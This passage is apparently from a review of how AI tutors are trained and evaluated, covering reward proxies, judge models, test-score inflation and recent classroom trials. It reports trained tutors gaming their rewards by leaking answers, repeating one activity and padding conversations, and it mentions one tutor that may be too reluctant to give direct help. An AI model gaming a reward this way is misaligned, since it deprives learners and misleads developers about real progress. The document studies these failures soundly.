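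The educators' comments suggest that both changes mattered. Two people coded a sample of the comments and found complaints about monotony in 19% to 25% of those on the retrained plans and at most 3% of those on the original ones. Responses that mentioned monotony had an average rating of 2.2, but those that didn't still averaged only 3.2, far below the original 4.46. Some of the educators who didn't mention the repetition may still have noticed it, but the generic wording probably explains a good part of the fall. An experiment that kept the new choices but let the model describe them in its own words would separate the two effects.

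More fundamentally, the educators' ratings had not followed the score even before training. Across the original plans, the correlation between ratings and scores was −0.15, which is not statistically significant. The 30 plans with the lowest scores received almost the same rating as the eight with the highest. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that optimising a valid measure can make it harmful, but they have not shown that this measure was valid to begin with, at least by the standard of educators' judgment. It may have been wrong from the start, which is a different failure from the one Goodhart described.

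The ratings can't settle this, because 90% of first-round ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little room for good plans to stand out. The score was also flawed because it depended partly on the learner's stage of learning, which neither the models nor a simple text classifier could reliably infer from the descriptions. The tutor therefore lost points for not using information it had not been given.

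Gemini wrote the original plans, and Qwen wrote the new ones after training. Educators didn't rate any plans that Qwen wrote before training. Those earlier Qwen plans had nearly the same score and variety as Gemini's for the same 30 learners, so the change of model probably doesn't explain the repetition, though it could explain a little of the fall in ratings.

The researchers tried two ways of repairing the score. First, they rescored the plans as if the learner progressed from one activity to the next. Repetition was then no longer the best plan in most situations, but the repetitive plans still scored higher than the originals, by 0.07 instead of 0.37. They also trained versions that corrected only one of the five kinds of choice in each example and left the others varied. These scored between 0.10 and 0.25, compared with about 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.40 for the repetitive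 one, so most of the available gain in the score came from repetition.

### Penalties

Penalties reduced leakage in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment, and a developer who uses a simulated student's success as a reward should include one. But a penalty only discourages leaks that the judges detect. A judge that checks for a stated answer may accept a series of questions that leaves the student only 2 + 3 to work out.

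Removing one shortcut can also leave another available. Chang and colleagues scored their tutor on eight aspects of teaching, including accuracy, leakage, guidance and emotional support. Average scores rose, but conversations grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. None of the eight scores measured the student's time, the reverse of the problem with ADVISOR's reward. A penalty for extra rounds brought the length back to 6.9 rounds. Scores for guidance and adaptation fell by a few points, but accuracy and leakage control improved. Much of the extra conversation was therefore probably unnecessary.

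A separate model that had not supplied the reward also rated the trained tutor well above its untrained version, and teachers in blind comparisons preferred the trained version about two-thirds of the time. But the trained tutor was a mid-sized model, and the teachers preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, which are larger and had only been given instructions on how to teach.

### Several judges

Requiring several judges to agree makes it harder for a tutor to exploit any one judge's errors. If two independent judges each miss 40% of leaks, both will miss only 16%. The benefit disappears if they miss the same ones. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran one model with two sets of instructions, one about leakage and one about helpfulness, and took two verdicts from each. That reduces random errors, but all four verdicts can still miss whatever the model tends to overlook. More judges also reject more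 good teaching. If each of four independent judges wrongly rejects 5% of good conversations, at least one judge will reject about 19% of them.

Different models can rate the same teaching very differently. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors*, GPT-5 rated 76% of its own factually correct replies as giving the student a clear next step, while a smaller model trained to assess tutoring rated only 20% of them that way. The smaller model's rankings matched people's preferences somewhat better, but it also scored a tutor too highly for asking general questions unrelated to the student's mistake.

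Checking a judge against teachers therefore matters more than adding another judge. Chang and colleagues checked several judges against two experienced teachers, who had compared 300 pairs of conversations. Their reward model agreed with the teachers on 82% of the pairs, and GPT-5.1 agreed on 78%. The scorer from MathTutorBench, a set of tests for AI tutors, agreed on only 51%, which is about chance. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used that scorer as an outside check on their tutors' teaching. It grades replies one at a time, which may be why it did so poorly on whole conversations.

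Even the best of these judges agreed with the teachers on only 69% of the pairs that were close in quality. These pairs matter most late in training, when the tutor's worst habits are gone and its remaining choices are close in quality. The figures also come from conversations produced before any tutor was trained against the judge, so agreement could be lower on conversations that training has selected for high scores.

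### Vetoes

A veto works best for errors that no amount of good teaching can excuse, such as dangerous medical advice. With an ordinary penalty, a tutor can still get a higher reward by leaking the answer. If the penalty λ is 0.5, a conversation that leaks the answer and gets the problem solved every time receives a reward of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for one that succeeds 40% of the time without leaking. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried a stricter version in which any rejected conversation received −λ, whether or not the student succeeded. With λ at 1.0, leakage fell from 18.4% to 5.3%, but the gain in solve rate also fell, from 24.7 to 12.6 percentage points.

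A veto suits answer leakage less well than medical safety, because beginners sometimes need to see a worked solution. In tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model trained for tutoring, leaked the answer in only 0.9% of conversations but raised the simulated student's solve rate by just 4.3 points. They suggest that the model may be too reluctant to give direct help to students who need it, though a small gain with a simulated student can't prove that. A developer could limit the veto to answers given before the student has made a serious attempt, but a judge would then have to distinguish serious attempts from token ones, such as repeatedly typing "idk".

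## Test scores and grades as measures of learning

An AI tutor may score well with a language-model judge without teaching students anything. The usual way to check whether it teaches is to test real students or look at their grades. Test scores and grades are still proxies for learning, and how far we can trust them depends on who wrote the test, when students took it, and what anyone stood to gain from a high score.

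### Five kinds of result

Evaluations of tutors mostly report one or more of these outcomes:

- A *developer's test* comes from the people who built or studied the tutor, and usually covers exactly what the tutor taught.
- A *standardised test* comes from an outside organisation that writes it for many schools. It usually covers a year or more of a subject.
- A *course grade* is an instructor's overall mark, which may combine exams with homework, attendance and participation.
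- A *delayed test* comes weeks or months after the teaching, and can be of either of the first two kinds.
- *Later attainment* is what students go on to do, such as passing the next course, graduating or earning more.

Later attainment is closest to what schools are for, but it is known too late to guide a tutor's design, and many other things influence it. Test scores carry some information about it. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) linked American school records to tax records and estimated that one year with a teacher one standard deviation better than average at raising test scores increased students' earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. Most of the teacher's effect on test scores had faded within a few years, so a delayed test can miss a benefit that appears in adulthood.

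Allensworth and Clark (2020) found that high-school grades in Chicago predicted college graduation much better than scores on the ACT, a standardised admissions test, even though instructors mark differently. Grades probably reflect months of turning up and handing in work, which also matter at college. That makes them useful for predicting how a student will do, but harder to interpret in a trial, where a change in grades may come from a change in work habits, marking or knowledge.

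Delayed tests can separate what students know from the effect of help they have just received. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gain from AI on unaided tests had shrunk to 0.21 SD a week later. Graders rated the essays that students wrote with AI 0.34 SD better than the control group's. On a second essay a week later, when nobody had AI, the gap was 0.24 SD. Students who had used AI mainly to write the first essay for them no longer had any advantage on the second, but there were only about seven of them, so this evidence is weak.

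### Tests that match the lesson

Tutoring systems appear much more effective on tests written locally by researchers or teachers than on standardised tests. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher (2016) combined 50 controlled evaluations of tutoring software from before the language-model era in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. The median gain was 0.66 SD. The average gain was 0.73 SD on local tests and 0.13 SD on standardised ones.

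It is tempting to conclude that the larger figure is an illusion, but the same amount of learning can produce both. Suppose a tutor teaches a few topics in algebra, and students get 14 percentage points more of the questions on those topics right. These invented figures show what happens on two tests:

| | Developer's test | Standardised test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on the tutored topics | 100% | 15% |
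| Gain on those questions | 14 points | 14 points |
| Gain on the whole test | 14 points | 2.1 points |
| SD of students' scores | 20 points | 16 points |
| Effect | 0.70 SD | 0.13 SD |

A standardised test shows a smaller gain because most of its questions cover material the tutor didn't teach. A test written by the tutor's developer may better measure whether students learned the material.

Students may also gain more on the developer's test than on standardised tests because its questions share the tutor's wording and layout. They could then do well on that test and badly on the same mathematics in another form. The control group may have spent less time on the topics the developer chose to test. The evaluations with standardised tests were also often large trials in ordinary schools, where nearly every kind of program has smaller effects. The averages can't separate these explanations.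 Comparing tutored and control students on the standardised questions about the tutored topics would help, because if dilution were the only cause, the gain on those questions would be as large as on the developer's test.

The same caution applies to a trial of an AI physics tutor at Harvard, in which students learned more than twice as much as in an active-learning class. Potkalitsky points out in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that the researchers wrote the tests themselves to cover the tutor's material, and reads the result as evidence for one carefully structured tutor over a short period. This reading seems right. The comparison was demanding because the other students had good teaching, but the test can't show how much physics the tutored students would know at the end of the year.

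### What became of two sigma

Bloom's estimate that personal tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations has motivated designers of tutoring software for forty years. He based it on the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Joseph Arthur Burke. They taught probability or cartography to children in grades 4, 5 and 8 for 11 class periods over three weeks, then tested them on those topics.

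A short unit on an unfamiliar topic, followed by a test of that unit, is about the most favourable design for producing a large effect. The tutored students also learned under mastery rules, with regular quizzes and extra help for anyone who fell short. Classes of ordinary size that followed mastery rules gained about one SD without individual tutoring. In a 2011 review, VanLehn noted that tutored students had to score 90% on a quiz before moving on, compared with 80% in the mastery classes. Some of the second SD of the tutored students' gain may therefore have come from the higher passing score.

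VanLehn's own estimate for human tutoring, from a much wider set of studies, was 0.79 SD, and his estimate for step-by-step software was 0.76. In 2020, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reviewed 96 randomised trials of tutoring programs for schoolchildren and estimated the effect at 0.37 SD, which is still one of the larger effects in education research. But a developer who expects two SD will regard almost any honest result as a failure, and may be tempted to use the kind of test that could produce an effect that large.

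### When something depends on the score

These problems can arise even when nobody is trying to raise the score by other means. When people do try, Campbell's law applies. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. His law resembles Goodhart's law but puts more emphasis on the damage to the activity. Campbell thought achievement tests were useful measures of ordinary teaching but lost their value once the scores became the goal.

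One of Campbell's examples was an early attempt to pay for software by results. In 1969 the schools of Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired a company to teach children who were behind, using teaching machines and individual lessons. The company's payment depended on each child's gain on a standardised test, and its lessons turned out to include questions from that test. Paying educational software vendors only for growth in achievement, as some people now propose, removes the incentive to pad out minutes of use but creates an incentive to teach the test questions.

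Nobody has to leak a question for scores to rise faster than learning. Researchers call this *score inflation*, and the usual way to detect it is to compare a test that carries consequences with one that doesn't. Kentucky introduced a state test in 1992 and gave cash rewards to schools whose results improved. Some of the state's students also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that had no consequences for schools. Koretz and Barron (1998) compared the two in fourth-grade mathematics between 1992 and 1996:

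| Test | Consequences for schools | Gain, 1992–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's state test | Yes | 0.61 SD |
| National Assessment | No | 0.17 SD |

Nearly three-quarters of the gain on the state test did not carry over. Differences in content could explain some of that. Teachers may also have concentrated on the topics and question formats that came up every year, which helps students on next year's version of the test but much less on anything else.

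In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's elementary schools, using the test answers of students in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes that showed two signs together. The first was scores that jumped one year and fell back the next, as they would if students hadn't learned the material. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many students in the same room, or students who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. They estimated that a teacher or administrator had cheated in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. Cheating became more common where the incentives were stronger.

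This evidence of cheating is statistical, but a later check supports it. In 2002 Chicago retested more than a hundred classrooms under supervision. Scores dropped sharply in the classes the method had flagged, but held up in classes with large gains and normal answer patterns.

Without stakes, however, students may not try. When Gneezy and colleagues (2019) offered students money just before a low-stakes mathematics test, American students did noticeably better, though they had no time to learn anything. Students in Shanghai did not improve, presumably because they were already trying. A tutor that made children more willing to persist with a dull test could raise their scores in the same way.

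### Lower grades at Maryland

Several large trials in ordinary courses, reported in 2026, reached opposite conclusions. The most discouraging results are in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues. In autumn 2025 they randomly assigned 30 University of Maryland instructors, who taught 2,379 undergraduates in total, either to add an AI study assistant to their course website or to teach as usual. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had chosen.

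Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Recorded participation, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. Students also viewed fewer pages of the course website (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD). The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

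When Liu and colleagues include every course in the trial, some of which they could match only with a similar course, the loss in grades shrinks to 0.29 SD and is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The abstract of their October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure.

About 73.8% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, a very broad category that includes both asking for an exam date and asking for an answer to copy. Another 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the students' own work.

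A more basic difficulty is that only about 15% of the students with access tried the assistant even once, a figure that Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out is missing from the abstract. About 40% of those who tried it had only one session, and most of the use was in one or two science and mathematics courses. Only two instructors had the assistant in its tutoring mode at the end of the term. That mode guides students towards an answer, whereas the default mode gives them the answer.

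The arithmetic supports Bartanen's doubts. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, a loss of 0.29 SD across everyone would require users to have lost an average of about 0.29/0.15, or nearly 2 SD. That loss would be about as large as the gain in Bloom's two-sigma tutoring result, though many of the users opened the chatbot only once. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the university's summary for its staff, states that the findings held even for students who had access and didn't use it. Students copying from this tool therefore probably didn't cause the lower grades.

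The instructors may have changed how they taught. An instructor who expects the assistant to handle questions may post fewer explanations or set fewer online quizzes, which would affect every student in the class. The results could also be due to chance, since with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers or a few who rarely use the course website could make a large difference. The two main results are also less independent than they look. If quizzes and discussion posts count towards the grade, a fall in participation lowers the grade directly, whether or not students know less.

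The study is evidence about adding a tool to a course, but very poor evidence about what happens to a student who learns with an AI tutor. Bartanen thinks it would be reasonable to dismiss the findings at this point. Dismissing them altogether goes too far, because the instructors were assigned at random and universities do give classes access to tools in this way. Maryland also had no obvious reason to want a bad result, since it had built the assistant and its provost, one of the researchers, had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

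### Higher exam scores at 19 universities

A month later, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Their trial ran over three semesters with 7,200 students, mostly in applied courses such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers encouraged instructors to design their own AI activities and gave them technical help. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and role-plays in which students interviewed simulated clients. Some classes started immediately, while a randomly chosen control group waited a term.

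The researchers measured learning with an exam taken without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. They used marks from before any *curving* (adjusting marks to fit a set distribution), because a curve can hide an improvement by the whole class. They compared each class's scores with those from earlier years of the same course. Scores rose by 0.32 SD more in classes with AI than in the control classes (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

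Engagement and satisfaction did not detectably change, with estimates of −0.07 and −0.11 SD. A developer who had tracked only attendance, time on the course website and student ratings would have concluded that the AI had no effect. The survey answers would have overstated the AI's benefit. Among respondents in the AI classes, those who said the AI had improved the course outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by 16 to 1, but course ratings were no better than in classes without it.

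These exams measure learning better than grades do, but each instructor designed the AI activities and taught the course that the exam covered. Almost half of the students who described what they valued mentioned practice and exam preparation. A tool that produces unlimited questions in the style of the final exam could raise scores on that exam more than it improves knowledge of statistics. Li and colleagues compare their effect with a median of 0.10 SD for interventions in schools, but that median comes from standardised tests, on which Kulik and Fletcher's findings suggest gains would be much smaller.

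They also attribute the result to letting instructors take the lead, rather than having researchers or administrators impose a tool. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because no group in the trial received a centrally designed tool. The instructors at Maryland also had some control, since they chose the course materials and could switch modes, though few of them made much use of it.

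### Eight weeks in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Teachers in half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Control classes had their usual lessons.

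Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was evaluating its own product, but a separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the test and scored it without knowing which students had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered material from the trial period, and the other half covered the wider curriculum and basics from earlier grades. This mix is a sensible compromise between a developer's test, which could exaggerate the benefit, and a standardised test, where eight weeks of teaching might barely affect scores.

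Google converts the gain over eight weeks into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. The conversion assumes that students in low- and middle-income countries normally gain about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year. At the 0.2 to 0.3 SD that the researchers in Taipei assumed, the same gain would equal 10 to 15 months. Years of learning are a poor unit for comparing trials, because the number depends as much on how quickly students usually progress as on what the program did.

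The stronger students benefited most. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in a student's starting score. The average can therefore improve while the gap between students widens, as happened in Atkinson's calculations for the reading programme. Google calls the larger benefit for stronger students the opposite of what it wants, and suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held the weaker students back.

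### A little practice in Arizona

Liu has also studied a tutor for younger students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that can talk, type and draw on a shared whiteboard. Teachers chose the problems. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on an end-of-year standardised test than similar students who solved fewer.

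The test is a strong measure of learning because the company didn't write it and it covers a whole year of mathematics. The comparison is weak, as in the Khan Academy study of heavy users, because keener students may have done more problems. In Maryland, by contrast, the assignment was random but the measure was hard to interpret. How widely used the program appears also depends on the threshold chosen. Barshay reports that half of the students reached two problems a week, but only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, the more usual recommendation.

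### Why the results point in different directions

The table leaves out Goblins, because only the other trials had random assignment.

| Trial | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, same courses only | Final course grades | −0.37 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, all courses | Final course grades | −0.29 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Course exams without AI | +0.32 SD |
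| Google | Mathematics test from an outside organisation | +0.26 SD |
| Chung and colleagues (Taipei) | Python exam on paper | +0.15 SD |
| *One Click Away* (Tennessee) | Nationally scaled mathematics scores | +0.06 to +0.08 SD |

The broadest test shows the smallest gain, as Kulik and Fletcher's averages suggest. But the trials differ in so many other ways that six results can't establish a pattern, and a broad test doesn't explain why one result is negative.

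The amount and kind of use is a more likely explanation. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes used it for at least 12 hours, because the teacher had put it in the timetable. At Maryland, the assistant was a link that most students ignored. Students also seem to have used the tools differently. Only 5% of the activity in Sierra Leone was in conversations where students mainly wanted direct answers, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages. Another Gemini model classified the conversations, so these figures deserve some caution, but the students were also working in pairs while a teacher walked round the room.

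What the AI replaced also matters. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and half an hour with a patient tutor may easily be better than half an hour in a crowded lesson. Maryland undergraduates already had lectures, office hours and probably a general chatbot, so the assistant added little, and could do harm if it led them or their instructor to drop something useful. The control group may also have been using ChatGPT, in which case the trial compared one chatbot with another.

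Finally, the same teaching could raise one measure and lower the other. Students who use an AI tutor for practice might learn slightly more but stop posting in the online discussion. Their exam scores would go up, but their grades may go down if discussion counts for a fifth of the grade. Maryland's results would be much easier to interpret alongside scores from a common, supervised exam in each pair of matching sections.

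### How seldom anyone measures learning

At least these trials measured something that students did after the teaching. Most research on language-model tutors does not get that far. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of conversational tutors, mainly from 2022 to August 2026, and recorded what each included:

| What the study included | Studies (of 88) |
|---|---|
| An evaluation of the quality of the teaching | 77 |
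| An explicit teaching policy | 62 |
| Any later outcome for the learner or the task | 34 |
| A measure of learning in real people | 10 |
| The whole path from estimating what the learner knows to an outcome | 9 |
| A test of transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

A study covered the "whole path" if its tutor estimated what the learner knew and used the estimate to choose what to do under an explicit policy, and the study then recorded an outcome. Only nine studies did this, so only they could show all the steps by which a tutor is supposed to adapt to a student working together. Even in those nine, the outcome could be a completed task rather than a test of learning. Six of the 20 tutors that estimated the learner's knowledge never used the estimate to choose an action.

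Some of the 88 papers were about simulated students or grading methods and had no reason to test anyone, so these counts are not failure rates. A fairer comparison is with the 62 studies that had an explicit teaching policy, of which 10 measured human learning. So few did probably because testing students takes more effort. A language model can grade a thousand conversations overnight, while a delayed test requires a school to give up lesson time twice and the same students to attend both sessions. Stanford SCALE's first 2026 review of AI in schools found the same preference for short-term outcomes, and some experiments consisted of a single 20-minute session.

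## How to specify what an AI tutor should achieve

Testing students costs far more than grading conversations, so developers will probably go on training tutors on proxies. There is a simple argument that this must eventually fail:

1. Nobody can observe learning while a tutor is teaching.
2. So any measure cheap enough to train a tutor on is a proxy.
3. The harder training pushes a proxy up, the more it favours cases where the proxy and learning part.
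4. So a tutor trained hard enough on a proxy will stop improving learning.

This conclusion is too general, because whether it holds depends on how a particular proxy goes wrong. If it held for every proxy, the choice of proxy would hardly matter, and developers could only limit how much they trained.

### What a lesson reveals

Nobody can observe lasting learning directly, but a lesson contains some evidence of it. One online practice platform for secondary schools swapped the first and last questions of a session for randomly chosen students, so the same question came early for some and late for others. Across 6,337 students, the share of correct answers was about 3 percentage points higher when a question came last. This method requires no extra testing time, but it measures improvement only within one session.

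In *Effective Evaluation of Online Learning Interventions with Surrogate Measures*, Prihar, Vanacore and colleagues tested whether a student's answer to the next problem could substitute for a post-test. They used 51 comparisons from experiments in ASSISTments, such as open questions against multiple choice. Across these comparisons, the effect on the next problem had a correlation of 0.62 with the effect on the post-test, so one accounts for about 38% of the variation in the other. The correlation was almost as strong for help requests (−0.59) but close to zero for response time (0.04). A neural network trained on the full record of clicks did no better than a count of right answers.

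Prihar and colleagues doubt that the post-tests measured learning, because students took them right after the assignment. Nobody in these experiments was trying to raise next-problem scores, but a tutor that chose the next problem could raise them by picking an easy one.

The claim about cost is mostly right for language-model tutors. Bassen and colleagues trained software on real test gains, but only in a short course with an immediate test. Delayed tests need many more students. A trial needs roughly 16/d² students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two tutors, or 1,600 per group for a difference of 0.1. Training compares thousands of small variations. The Sierra Leone trial compared one version of Gemini with ordinary lessons. Its data collection ended in December 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record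 their trials, and its technical report is dated May 2026.

### How much of a high score is real

The claim about stronger optimisation is the most important one, and it has a mathematical form. Suppose a developer compares many versions of a tutor. Let L be how much more a version improves learning than the average version does, and let E be everything else that affects its score. The proxy is then P = L + E. If L and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected learning gain of a version that scores p is

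p · σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_E²)

where σ_L² and σ_E² are the variances of L and E. This is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of L from P, which is their covariance divided by the variance of P. Since E is independent of L, the covariance is just σ_L². With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real.

The table shows what happens when a developer keeps the highest-scoring version, if true effects and errors both have a spread of 0.1 SD:

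| Versions compared | Score of the best version | Its expected real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 SD | 0.11 SD |
| 100 | 0.35 SD | 0.18 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.46 SD | 0.23 SD |
| 10,000 | 0.54 SD | 0.27 SD |

As the search widens, the proxy score overstates the real learning gain by a growing margin. The real gain also keeps growing, so students still benefit from harder optimisation in this case.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes of pushing a proxy ever higher:

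| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, although the proxy stops distinguishing between the best options |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

The normal case above is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the goal and the error to be related. If their covariance is c, the expected gain becomes

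p · (σ_L² + c) / (σ_L² + σ_E² + 2c)

In tutoring, the error is unlikely to be independent of learning. Showing the answer raises the score on the current problem and lowers later learning, which makes c negative. If σ_L² = 1, σ_E² = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less learning. This reversal can happen only if the error varies more than learning does. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result assumes that the error varies less than learning, so it does not apply to a poor proxy.

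Extreme errors cause a different problem. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of learning, and learning is not heavy-tailed, then nearly all of the very highest scores are high because of error. The expected learning gain at those scores falls back towards the average, so selecting more strongly for high scores eventually produces no more learning than not selecting at all.

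Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse example, in which large errors also tend to occur where the goal is small. The expected value of the goal among options scoring above m then falls roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes the tail of the error. With b = 3, doubling m cuts the expected value to about a quarter. The example proves that a reversal is possible, but because they chose the relationship between goal and error, it doesn't show how often real proxies behave this way. They suggest measuring the tails in real applications.

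Many tutoring proxies have a maximum. A tutor can't get students to solve more than 100% of problems, for example, so the main concern is which behaviour gets closest to that limit. That behaviour was giving away answers when the reward was based only on a simulated student's success, and repeating the same activity when it was the teaching score. Both were easy to recognise from the tutor's output once someone looked.

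Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no formal objective for general-purpose AI fully captures what developers want, and that training never fully achieves even the objective it is given. They regard the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation eventually becomes harmful, as the plausible default because the favourable cases require narrow conditions. Since nobody can know in advance when the harm will begin, they call for a limit on optimisation.

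The mathematics doesn't establish that default, since the harmful cases require conditions too. A tutor's developer also doesn't have to find the turning point in advance, because they can give students unaided tests at several stages of the tutor's training and stop when the results stop improving. Some students might have a few poor lessons, but a school can switch the tutor off. Maier and colleagues worry about systems capable enough to resist correction, for which trial and error could reveal a problem too late.

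A tutor trained on a proxy will stop improving learning if the remaining ways to raise the proxy don't teach, and will do harm if they replace teaching. Either can happen early in training, or not at all. In Taipei, rewarding a tutor for suitable difficulty helped real students, although a network had exploited the same reward in simulation.

### Paying teachers for test scores

Economists have studied a version of this problem in teachers' pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

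In the simplest version of their model, a teacher divides limited attention between basic skills, which the school can test, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. Teachers don't mind doing a certain amount of work, so a teacher on a fixed salary will teach some of both if the school asks. Once the school adds a bonus for test scores, only attention to basic skills earns extra money, so the teacher gives all of it to basic skills. If the school needs at least some of both, the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

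Usually the two tasks compete less completely. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is then

B₁ − k · B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking, and k is how much effort on thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If thinking is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero. But k can also be negative, because students who are fluent in the basics may be easier to teach to think. In that case the school should pay *more* than B₁, so the model isn't a general argument against rewarding test scores.

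The paper also describes a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who leaked answers for much the same reason that AI tutors do. She was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Like a teacher, a tutoring program has to divide up the student's time. In a half-hour session, a reward for right answers favours quick drill over a slow discussion of why a method works. The comparison is weaker for teachers on fixed salaries, who may still care about the class without a bonus, whereas a tutor without a training reward behaves as its earlier training and instructions have shaped it. That can be good enough, since teachers preferred the larger models, which were given only instructions, over Chang and colleagues' trained tutor.

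Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two alternatives to weak incentives. An employer can give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give another person the rest. For a school, that could mean a heavily optimised program for vocabulary, where the number of words remembered is most of what matters, and a teacher or lightly trained tutor for essays and proofs. An employer can also use rules instead of payments. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to measure, which is a good reason to forbid some things a tutor might do.

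### Writing the goal down

A useful goal for a unit on linear equations might be that, four weeks after the unit and without AI, students can solve more equations and unfamiliar word problems than similar students taught as usual. It would also limit time with the tutor to ten hours and require that the weakest quarter of the class not fall further behind.

This goal covers retention, transfer, the student's time and who benefits. But it is nearly useless as a training signal, because the result isn't known until a month later. A developer therefore also has to specify what the training will reward and how to detect if that reward stops tracking the goal. Each available method has drawbacks.

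**Rewarding results on delayed, unaided tests** is the most direct method. Atkinson's vocabulary experiment shows that it can work when a good model of memory predicts the later result. A language-model tutor has no such model of memory, and it is hard to tell from one late score which of the tutor's hundreds of replies helped. Delayed tests are therefore more practical for choosing between five finished versions of a tutor than for training one.

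**Keeping a separate measure out of training.** If the training score rises while the separate measure stays flat, the developer knows that something has gone wrong. But the measure has to have different weaknesses from the reward. Adak and colleagues warn that a verifier can share the biases of the reward model or the simulated student. A developer who trains 100 versions and releases the one with the best score on the separate measure should also expect that score to be inflated, because it was used to make the choice. The final version therefore needs a newly written test.

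**Predicting long-run outcomes from short-run ones.** Medical researchers often can't wait to see how long patients survive, so they use early signs such as tumour size, which they call *surrogates*. Education researchers can do the same with earnings or later courses. They take records of past students, work out how early results predict the later one, and apply the formula to students in a new trial. Suppose the predicted chance of passing next year's course is

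0.2 + 0.5 × (share right on a delayed test) + 0.2 × (attendance)

If a tutor raises test results by 10 percentage points and attendance by 5, the predicted pass rate rises by 5 + 1 = 6 points. This prediction is right only if the tutor affects passing entirely through those two measures and they still predict passing as they did before. AI can easily break the second condition. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, better homework predicted better exam results until students had AI to do it. A formula that included homework would have predicted that chatbots were raising exam scores. Surrogates are therefore safer for evaluating a tutor than for training it, and they should leave out anything the tutor can raise directly.

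A hard limit on giving answers is easy to state, and a developer can find many violations in the conversation records. But it keeps worked solutions from some beginners, and it doesn't stop students from getting answers from another chatbot.

**Randomised comparison groups.** A company that updates its tutor can leave a random selection of classes on the old version for a term. This shows more clearly than any other method what would have happened without the change. The drawback is that some students get the worse version, and nobody knows beforehand which that is. Trials that assign whole classes are also less precise than trials that assign the same number of students individually. The Sierra Leone trial's 1,763 students were in only 48 classes, which helps explain its wide margin of error. Adjusting for students' earlier scores makes the results much more precise. If those scores have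 a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, the adjustment roughly halves the number of students needed in a trial that assigns them individually.

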